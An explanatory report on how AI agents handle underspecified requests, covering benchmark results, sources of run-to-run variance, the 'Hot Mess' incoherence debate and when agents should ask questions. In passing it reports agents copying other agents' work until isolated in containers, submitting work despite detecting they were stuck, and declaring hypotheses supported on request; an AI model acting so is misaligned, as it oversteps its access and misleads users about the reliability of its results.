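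TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements, and hidden tests check all of them. The partial instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. AI agents drafted the tasks from complete specifications, and human experts then checked that the project contained enough evidence to infer every missing requirement.

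Each model worked under three conditions. With full instructions, it received all five requirements. With partial instructions, it was told that the owner's messages were evidence and might be incomplete or wrong about causes, and that it should inspect the project. In the literal condition, it received the same partial instructions but had to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification. The table gives the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

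| Model | Full, first submission | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69% | 2% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 61% | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 11% | 28% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 19% | 25% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 9% | 11% | 31% |
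| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 83% | 6% | 19% | 45% |

On the first submission, the models' success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. This drop is partly due to the study's design, because the partial instructions always left out at least three requirements and missing a single requirement counted as failure. The share of individual requirements that the models met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. But the models had access to evidence of the missing requirements and the prompt told them to look for it, so the omissions alone cannot explain the drop.

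Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when they looked for evidence than when they followed the request literally. They were better at finding requirements in software than in research. An agent can often see that a program breaks a rule by running it, but a research plan with no control group runs without error, so the agent has to find that requirement by reading.

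### Feedback and planning

Complaints from the simulated owner helped, but no model did as well as it did with full instructions. After the first submission, the owner complained about unmet requirements, and models met 37 to 59% of these by the next submission. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner mentioned them.

A complaint describes one consequence, and the agent must work out the rule behind it. In one task, the owner reports that a program finished reading a response from a website but never closed the connection. The rule is that the program must close the connection whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case will leave the other two broken, and its own test will still pass if it covers only that case.

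In another task, models used the same material very differently. An owner wants a nightly check that servers still match their declared settings. The request covers one of the five requirements, and the project's documentation and recorded runs reveal the rest. Kimi-K3 worked out two unstated requirements from the records and met three of the five on its first submission. GPT-5.6-Luna met only one at first, but it learned from each complaint and met all five on its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never improved. It fixed the symptom the owner had reported but missed the rule behind it, and later submitted unchanged work twice.

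Liu and colleagues also tested a plan mode, in which the agent had to investigate the project and write a plan before it could edit anything. With plan mode, the share of tasks solved on the first submission stayed at 3% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and fell from 22% to 17% for Kimi-K3 and from 25% to 22% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The test used a simple form of planning and three models, so a better design might still help. A user could also read the plan and correct it, which nobody did in this test.

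### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed agent runs with partial instructions and assigned each one a main cause of failure. The sample included runs from the eight models above and four smaller ones.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up its own rule although the project documented a different one | 25 |
| The agent's own test showed the problem, but it never fixed it | 21 |
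| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked before | 4 |
| The run broke down, for example because the agent kept repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five rows cover 72 runs in which the agent mishandled available evidence. Most of the breakdowns came from the smaller models, which had 18 failed runs, 14 of which ended in a breakdown. Of the other 82 runs, at least 68 failed because the agent mishandled evidence.

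Agents in the largest group kept defending a rule they had invented from one submission to the next, even though the right one was written down. Adding a document to the project therefore does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. If a rule matters, it is safer to put it in the request or point to the exact file that contains it.

The ten runs that followed a mistaken belief are different because the agent did roughly what the owner suggested. In one TiGanEval task, the owner proposes splitting database commands at every comma, which would break up the quoted values that contain commas. An agent that notices this should use a different method, but it should also tell the owner, who may have had a reason for the suggestion.

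### Ten gaps in one task

Even an agent that fills most gaps correctly will often get at least one wrong on a long task. Suppose a task has ten gaps and the agent fills each correctly 90% of the time. If the gaps are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on another, the chance of filling all ten correctly is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If an agent has to fill ten gaps and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right in about 35% of runs. To get all ten right in 90% of runs, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each gap. The 90% chance per gap is only an illustration. Yang and colleagues found that models guess common conventions far more reliably than requirements that apply only in special cases, so a real task would mix easy and hard gaps. If the agent were right 98% of the time on eight gaps and 58% of the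 time on the other two, its average would still be 90%, but it would fill all ten correctly in only about 29% of runs.

Gaps are rarely independent, because several often depend on the same fact. In the sales report, the dates of the financial year determine which orders to count, which months to chart and which earlier quarter to use for comparison. If an agent fills ten independent gaps and gets each right 90% of the time, it makes an average of one wrong choice per run, and the errors are spread across many runs. If all ten gaps depend on one fact that the agent gets right 90% of the time, the average is still one, but 90% of runs are entirely correct and the other 10% have all ten wrong choices.

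The TiGanEval results show some of this clustering. With partial instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met 66.3% of individual requirements on its first submission. It met all five of a task's requirements in 25% of tasks, compared with the 13% or so (0.663⁵) expected if the requirements were independent and equally hard. Part of the difference arises because some tasks were easier than others, but requirements within a task can also be linked. In the server task, GPT-5.6-Luna corrected how the program identified a recurring problem, and that fix also met another requirement that the owner had never mentioned.

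Dependence can also lower the chance of a fully correct run below 35%, when a good choice on one point makes a good choice on another harder. For example, an agent that rightly lists every disagreement between sources may push the sales report over its five-page limit. The more common kind of dependence helps people who write instructions, because one sentence giving the dates of the financial year can close several gaps at once.

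## Testing instructions by running them more than once

A user can find gaps in a request by giving it to the agent several times before relying on the result. If five runs of the sales report produce three tables for January to March and two for April to June, the request didn't specify the dates, and the user can fix it by adding one sentence that does. Five matching reports are harder to interpret, because every run may have made the same wrong guess.

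### Why the same request produces different work

For each token it writes, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it always picks the likeliest, but the output can still vary. *STALE (2026)*, a test of agents' memory, lists causes on the provider's side, such as how its computers group requests from different users. The effect on short answers is small. In *MemCode (2026)*, six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540, and the AI judge that graded them may account for some of the difference.

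Small differences can grow over a long task because each step depends on the ones before it. An agent that happens to open the orders table first reads different things from one that starts with the dashboard. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. On about half of the questions, runs of the Llama model first diverged at the second step. In *SaaS-Bench (2026)*, a test on office software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had very different outcomes in three attempts at the same human-resources workflow.

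Many differences between runs are harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied more in the details they passed to those tools. This variation was not significantly related to success, so it makes more sense to compare the finished work than the individual steps.

### Comparing the results

The runs must be independent. In a trial of the experiment for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), some agents found and copied other agents' work, so the researchers sealed each agent in its own container. A user can give each run its own copy of the files and no access to email or the live database, which also prevents the test from doing damage.

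Gao and Xiao then gave 150 Claude Code agents, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the same instructions and ten years of trading data for one investment fund. One task was to estimate how fast trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but the middle half from agents that used the same measure spanned at most 0.25 points. On a question about market efficiency, by contrast, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

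To find out why the sales report differs between runs, a user can group the runs by result and look for the earliest choice that separates the groups. The user can then add that choice to the request and run it again to check whether it caused the difference. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce 72 published figures, their results varied between runs even when they had a description of the methods. The researchers found four choices that the published study had not documented, including how to treat the code 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in a question about income. These choices changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. Once the agents had the original code, which settled all four choices, they reproduced every figure.

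The comparison should include the conclusions as well as the numbers. In another experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported a hypothesis. The share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

Agents should not settle the differences among themselves. When Gao and Xiao gave each agent a written review by another AI, the spread of results stayed almost the same. Showing the agents five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The user still has to decide which measure the report needs.

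### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of repeated results into two parts. Bias is the difference between the average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct total for a region is 100. The table shows three sets of five runs.

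| Results | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 96, 104, 96, 100 | 100 | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 100% |
| 104, 104, 104, 104, 104 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 104, 104, 104, 104, 100 | 103.2 | 10.24 | 2.56 | 12.8 | 20% |

A user who sees 104, 96 and 100 knows that something is wrong, but five results of 104 look trustworthy even though each is off by four. The top and bottom rows have the same error but very different shares, so the share describes the kind of error a model makes, not its size.

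When work is scored pass or fail, an agent that passes a test with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias squared and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Variance's share of the error is therefore *p*. Over many tests, this share is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the agent tried again.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division to study how AI systems fail. They called the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested models that were current in summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

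The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For most multiple-choice questions, the leading models gave a probability for each option. Bias was the distance between the model's average probabilities and the correct answer, and variance was the typical distance between a single answer and that average. For software repair, the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed, and split the error into bias and variance as in the pass-or-fail case above.

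Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions in every setting they measured. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were much less consistent.

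Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), made fewer errors on questions of all difficulties. The share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

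Giving models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them think for longer, improved their accuracy. It also slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Sonnet 4, but this reduction was much smaller than the difference in that share between short and long answers to the same question.

### Objections to the word "incoherence"

Critics objected more to the researchers' conclusions than to their measurements. The paper suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) replied that "incoherent" normally describes self-defeating behaviour, while the paper uses it for the fraction of error that comes from variation in a model's answers. By that definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a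 model that is nearly always right can count as highly incoherent if its few errors vary. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. He defended the finding about task length as extremely robust and called the relationship with intelligence complex. He noted that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of three settings. But one of those two was a small survey of people's opinions and the other was the experiment with imitation models, so neither is strong evidence about large language models.

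*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the link between length and variance could come from the questions rather than from any weakness of the models. The objection weakens the hot mess paper's explanation, but someone who delegates a long task should expect varied results whatever the cause.

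The tasks in these experiments had definite correct answers, so much of the variance probably had nothing to do with missing instructions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the combined measure does not distinguish between failures with different causes and fixes.

### Results from newer models

Studies of newer models suggest that many errors recur from run to run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run? (2026)* examined the results of 23 models on software repairs. It interprets them using an imaginary agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard issues, solving 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of its failures are on hard issues. A retry would fix only 18% of its failures, which is also the share of its error due to variance. Real agents behaved largely like this, though the 18% figure applies only to the imaginary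 one. The study still found enough unlucky runs to make retrying worthwhile.

This fits poorly with the claim in the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues that variance dominates the errors on long tasks. But the studies scored different things. An agent can pass different unit tests on every attempt and never solve the whole issue.

*MortarBench (2026)* tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. When GPT-5.5 got a question wrong with one set, it was 6.8 times as likely to get it wrong with the other as when it got the first one right. For a Gemini model, the figure was 10.7. Random slips alone would give a figure of 1, and part of the difference is due to some questions being harder than others.

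Errors can also cluster within a single run. *CLASHarness (2026)*, which tests agents on computer tasks that each have several automatic checks, found that most models tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and two other leading models, the clustering remained on easy and intermediate tasks after an adjustment for difficulty. The paper attributes the clustering to misunderstandings that spoil the whole task.

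### How many runs are enough

Suppose a request has two readings, and the agent takes one of them with probability *p* in each independent run. The chance that all *n* runs agree, and so hide the gap, is

*pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

| How often the agent takes each reading | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 70% and 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
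| 90% and 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% and 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Five runs will usually reveal both readings of an ambiguous instruction if the model is equally likely to choose either, but they will probably miss one if the model chooses the other 90% of the time. In that case, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both. For a long task, that many runs could cost more than having someone read the request carefully.

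If a request has ten independent gaps, and the model fills each one one way in 90% of runs and another way in 10%, five runs would agree on everything only about 0.5% of the time. The user would almost certainly see some disagreement, but on average it would reveal only about four of the gaps, and fixing those would leave about six in the request. Testing a small part of the job, such as the page for one region, could save money but would miss gaps that matter only elsewhere.

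### Wrong readings that every run shares

The test cannot reveal a gap that the agent always fills in the same way. If every run uses calendar quarters, the reports will agree however many there are. A majority vote doesn't help, because it selects the most common reading, right or wrong. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

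Agreement between runs is still a good sign. In Mehta's experiment, models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where ten runs took at most two different paths, compared with 41 to 65% where they took four or more. But even the consistent runs were wrong 13 to 18% of the time.

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a trend line. None used a method based on relative changes, though 58% of human research teams had done so in an earlier study with similar questions. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to choose a trend line.

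A different model may fill the gap differently. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. At those rates, five Codex runs would all agree about 87% of the time, while five runs drawn from the Claude agents would all agree less than 10% of the time. A user who tested the request only with Codex would probably not notice that "volume" was ambiguous.

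Different models can also make the same ordinary mistakes, so using several does not fully solve the problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents (2026)*, programs that different agents wrote in different programming languages failed on the same parts of a specification. For example, one program was supposed to find the smallest circle around three points but drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

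Another approach is to ask a model to list the open choices before any work begins. Gao and Xiao did this with ten published studies. One agent read each study and its data and listed 138 to 266 options, and a separate agent judged which were valid. Such a list can include interpretations that would not appear in any run, but these agents had far more material to work from than a short request provides. A person would also need to pick out the few choices that matter from the list for a sales report.

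### Differences that do not come from gaps

Results can also differ between runs when the instructions are clear. If the request says April to June and one run in five leaves out June, the agent made an ordinary mistake, and rewriting the dates will not help.

Tests on programming tasks show that disagreement between runs is often misleading. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method that writes several programs from the same request and asks the user questions when they behave differently. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only about 17% of the method's questions matched a new point that needed clarifying. Some of the other questions were badly chosen or repeated, but programming errors also made programs behave differently even where the requirements were clear.

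Fang and colleagues' own method tests one suspected gap at a time. It writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it, so a single faulty program has little influence. If the two groups' outputs differ, the choice of answer affects what the program does. With GPT-5-mini, this check raised the share of useful questions from 28% to 36%, but it also missed slightly more of the real gaps.

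A user can adapt the idea to the sales report. Suppose several runs disagree about the total for one region, and the user suspects that the agent is handling returned orders differently each time. They can write two versions of the request, one telling the agent to subtract returns from the quarter when the item was sold and the other from the quarter when it was returned, then run each three times. If the totals agree within each group but differ between the groups, the original request needs a rule about returns. If they still vary within a group, the agent is either making mistakes or filling some other gap, and the user will have to read the trajectories to find out which.

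## When an agent should stop and ask

Rerunning a request can reveal gaps before the real job starts, but some will remain. An agent that finds a gap during the job can guess, look for evidence or ask the user. Asking interrupts the user's other work and may leave the agent waiting for a reply.

### Weighing a question against its cost

An agent should ask when

*p* × *G* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the gap matters, *G* is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the answer, and *c* is the burden of interrupting the user. The left side is the value of information, and both sides must use the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

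Suppose a sales report with the wrong dates takes the user two hours to fix, and answering a question takes five minutes. If the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong dates, asking saves an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes of fixing. Even at a 5% chance, it saves six minutes, slightly more than the five spent answering. A badly worded heading takes one minute to fix, so the agent shouldn't ask about it even if it is sure to guess wrong. It also shouldn't ask which exchange rate to use if the quarter had no foreign sales, because the answer wouldn't change the report.

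The rule is harder to apply because the agent has to estimate *p* itself. An agent that doesn't notice the two meanings of "first quarter" behaves as if *p* were zero. *G* also changes during the run, usually for the worse.

### What agents gained by asking

In the LHAW tests, which delete information from complete requests, Pu and colleagues also let agents question a simulated user, another language model that answered only from the original request. The researchers told the agents that information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so the agents probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use.

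| Benchmark | Model | Pass@3 without questions | Pass@3 with questions | Runs in which it asked | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 48% | 0.08 |
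| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 37% | 18% | 0.24 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 34% | 40% | 87% | 0.04 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 79% | 0.04 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 36% | 32% | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 81% | 0.08 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0.00 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column divides the rise in pass@3, in percentage points, by the number of questions the model asked. On MCP-Atlas, for example, Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions. It asked most often on all three benchmarks. Its gain per question was the lowest on MCP-Atlas and tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the lowest on TheAgentCompany.

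A model can have a low average gain per question without asking too much. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 22 points, while the other models seldom asked and gained little. The highest gain per question in the table was Gemini 3 Pro's on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose less than GPT-5.2's. Under the rule above, an agent should keep asking until the drawbacks of the next question outweigh its benefit, regardless of the average gain.

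Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user on MCP-Atlas, and measured the share of each task's checks that it passed. When the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 62 more questions and gained another 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per extra question. When a supervisor was waiting to answer, it asked 80 more questions and gained another 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. When the user was busy but available, it asked 241 questions in total and gained 23.8 points. One sentence about availability can therefore change how much an agent asks, at least for this model.

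Many of the questions were poor. An AI judge found faulty wording in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions and 45% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, most often because the agent had asked several questions at once. Real users may mind this less, since three numbered questions in one message interrupt them only once. A more serious fault, found in 35 to 47% of these runs depending on the model, was asking about the wrong thing, such as a detail the agent could have looked up. The judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of its runs. However, asking too little was more common among runs that failed despite a question (48%) than among all runs with questions (26%).

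### How the value of an answer changes during a run

Gulati and colleagues express the loss from waiting as an upper limit:

VOI*<sub>d</sub>*(*t*) ≤ VOI*<sub>d</sub>*(0) × (1 − *C<sub>d</sub>*(*t*))

VOI*<sub>d</sub>*(*t*) is the value of learning a missing fact at time *t*, where *d* is the kind of fact (goal, constraint, input or context). *C<sub>d</sub>*(*t*) is commitment, the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on that fact. If 24 of the first 30 actions depend on it, commitment is 0.8, and learning the fact is worth at most a fifth of what it was worth at the start, possibly less because reworking finished material takes effort and can introduce new errors.

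Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise quickly for goals and context, which shape nearly every action, and steadily for inputs, which affect only the steps that use them. They expected learning about a constraint late to be disruptive, because the constraint can conflict with work already done.

The inequality is a modelling assumption and can't give exact values. It treats every dependent action as lost, although an agent can rerun a database query in seconds. If the first action depends on the missing fact, commitment is 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, even though the agent would only have to redo one action. The inequality is still a good reason to ask before starting work that depends on the missing fact.

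To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing fact in 84 LHAW variants at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They based these points on the average length of runs with complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions. For comparison, other runs had the fact from the start or never received it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only, in more than 6,000 runs altogether. The table gives pass@3, and "pairs" counts combinations of a model and a task.

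| Benchmark and missing fact | Pairs | Never | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
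| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
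| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the run did almost as well as those that had it from the start. By halfway, the benefit had almost gone. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually and still helped slightly at halfway, perhaps because agents had found some of it by exploring. These runs took only 6 to 20 actions when the instructions were complete, so the 10% point was the first or second action. The samples were also small. For goals, the fall from 0.78 to 0.44 was a drop from 14 to 8 successful pairs out of 18.

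The other benchmarks don't show the same narrow window. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, where runs took up to 121 actions, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. Some late messages there led to better results than complete instructions, possibly by chance or because a separate message is easier to notice than one line in a long request.

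A user who remembers a requirement late in a software repair should still pass it on. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint at 90% of the run scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it, and late information about goals and inputs helped too. The study's abstract is therefore wrong about SWE-Bench Pro when it states that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. The claim fits inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.25 with an answer at 90% and 0.33 with no answer, but that is a difference of about two pairs in 28. Delay does add extra work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the message at 10% of the run had already taken an average of 0.7 actions with no counterpart in a fully informed run, and this average rose to 10.4 when the message came at 90%.

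In 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could choose when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, with the first question at 50% on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from the short MCP-Atlas tasks.

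### The decision with measured gains

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a short task like those in MCP-Atlas has a goal gap that matters. The value of asking, as an increase in the chance of success, is:

- At 10% of the run: 0.3 × (0.78 − 0.40) = 0.114
- At 50% of the run: 0.3 × (0.44 − 0.40) = 0.012

If a failed task wastes two hours of the user's time, the early question saves about 14 minutes on average and the late one less than two. If the interruption takes five minutes, only the early question is worthwhile, and it remains so as long as the chance that the gap matters exceeds about 11%. The late question would save only 4.8 minutes even if the gap were certain to matter.

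The same question halfway through a SWE-Bench Pro task is worth 0.3 × (0.67 − 0.46) = 0.063, or about 7.5 minutes, so the agent should still ask. All these gains come from small samples and measure success in at least one of three attempts. The 0.012 comes from a difference of less than one pair and is best treated as close to zero. A user can still apply the method with rough guesses, since the early and late values on MCP-Atlas differ nearly tenfold.

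### Looking around before asking

An agent should ask early, but only after a first look at its files or data. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that the agents couldn't resolve by searching. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent can't ask, for example, which of seven similar rating columns to use until it has seen them.

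Reading files rarely commits an agent to anything, so the best time to ask is usually after it has inspected what is available and before it takes the first action that depends on the answer. For the sales report, the agent should ask after listing the tables at step one and before writing the query at step two.

Evidence from larger projects supports this order. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. In the standard procedure, an agent could read the project files and question a simulated client, but had to finish asking before it wrote any code. The table gives the share of tasks in which the software passed every test.

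| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Agents that could alternate between asking questions and coding also gave worse answers when tested on their understanding of the requirements. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with new answers, but did not test this explanation. The comparison covers only two of the nine models in the study, both among the weaker ones.

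Even the best model in SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 67% of the projects under the standard procedure. One reason may be that agents stop asking too soon. When they ended the conversation, they had learned the full details of only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. They also got 3 to 6% of the fully explained requirements wrong when tested afterwards, so it would make sense to have the agent write down how it understands the answers before it starts building.

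### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on software repairs, with either a full description of the problem or a vague summary. Without encouragement to ask questions, the models almost never did. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice in 89% of cases, asking when it had a summary and not asking when it had the full description. Llama 3.1 70B asked in nearly every case, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Telling an agent to ask more can therefore produce many needless questions or have no effect.

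When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and used six questions, some about details it could have found in the code. Its success rate was slightly lower than Sonnet 4's.

Newer models still had trouble in HiL-Bench when tasks left out information. With complete information, four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, they solved 5 to 39%. On software tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The benchmark made these drops severe by requiring an agent to resolve every gap to pass.

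Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models and Claude Opus 4.6 failed for different reasons. The GPT models seldom detected a gap and proceeded confidently on a wrong assumption. Claude more often detected that it was stuck, but sometimes submitted its work anyway. Better detection of uncertainty would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed to act on the uncertainty it detected.

### Choosing which questions to ask

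A good set of questions covers most of the gaps without wasting the user's time. HiL-Bench combines these aims in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are about a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best on software tasks, 41.1%.

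CONTRA, the method by Fang and colleagues, compares programs written under two plausible answers to a question. It first collects many candidate questions and drops those that are irrelevant to what the program must do or that the request already answers. It then runs this comparison only on the remaining questions, to check directly that *G* is not zero. After each reply, it reconsiders which questions still need asking.

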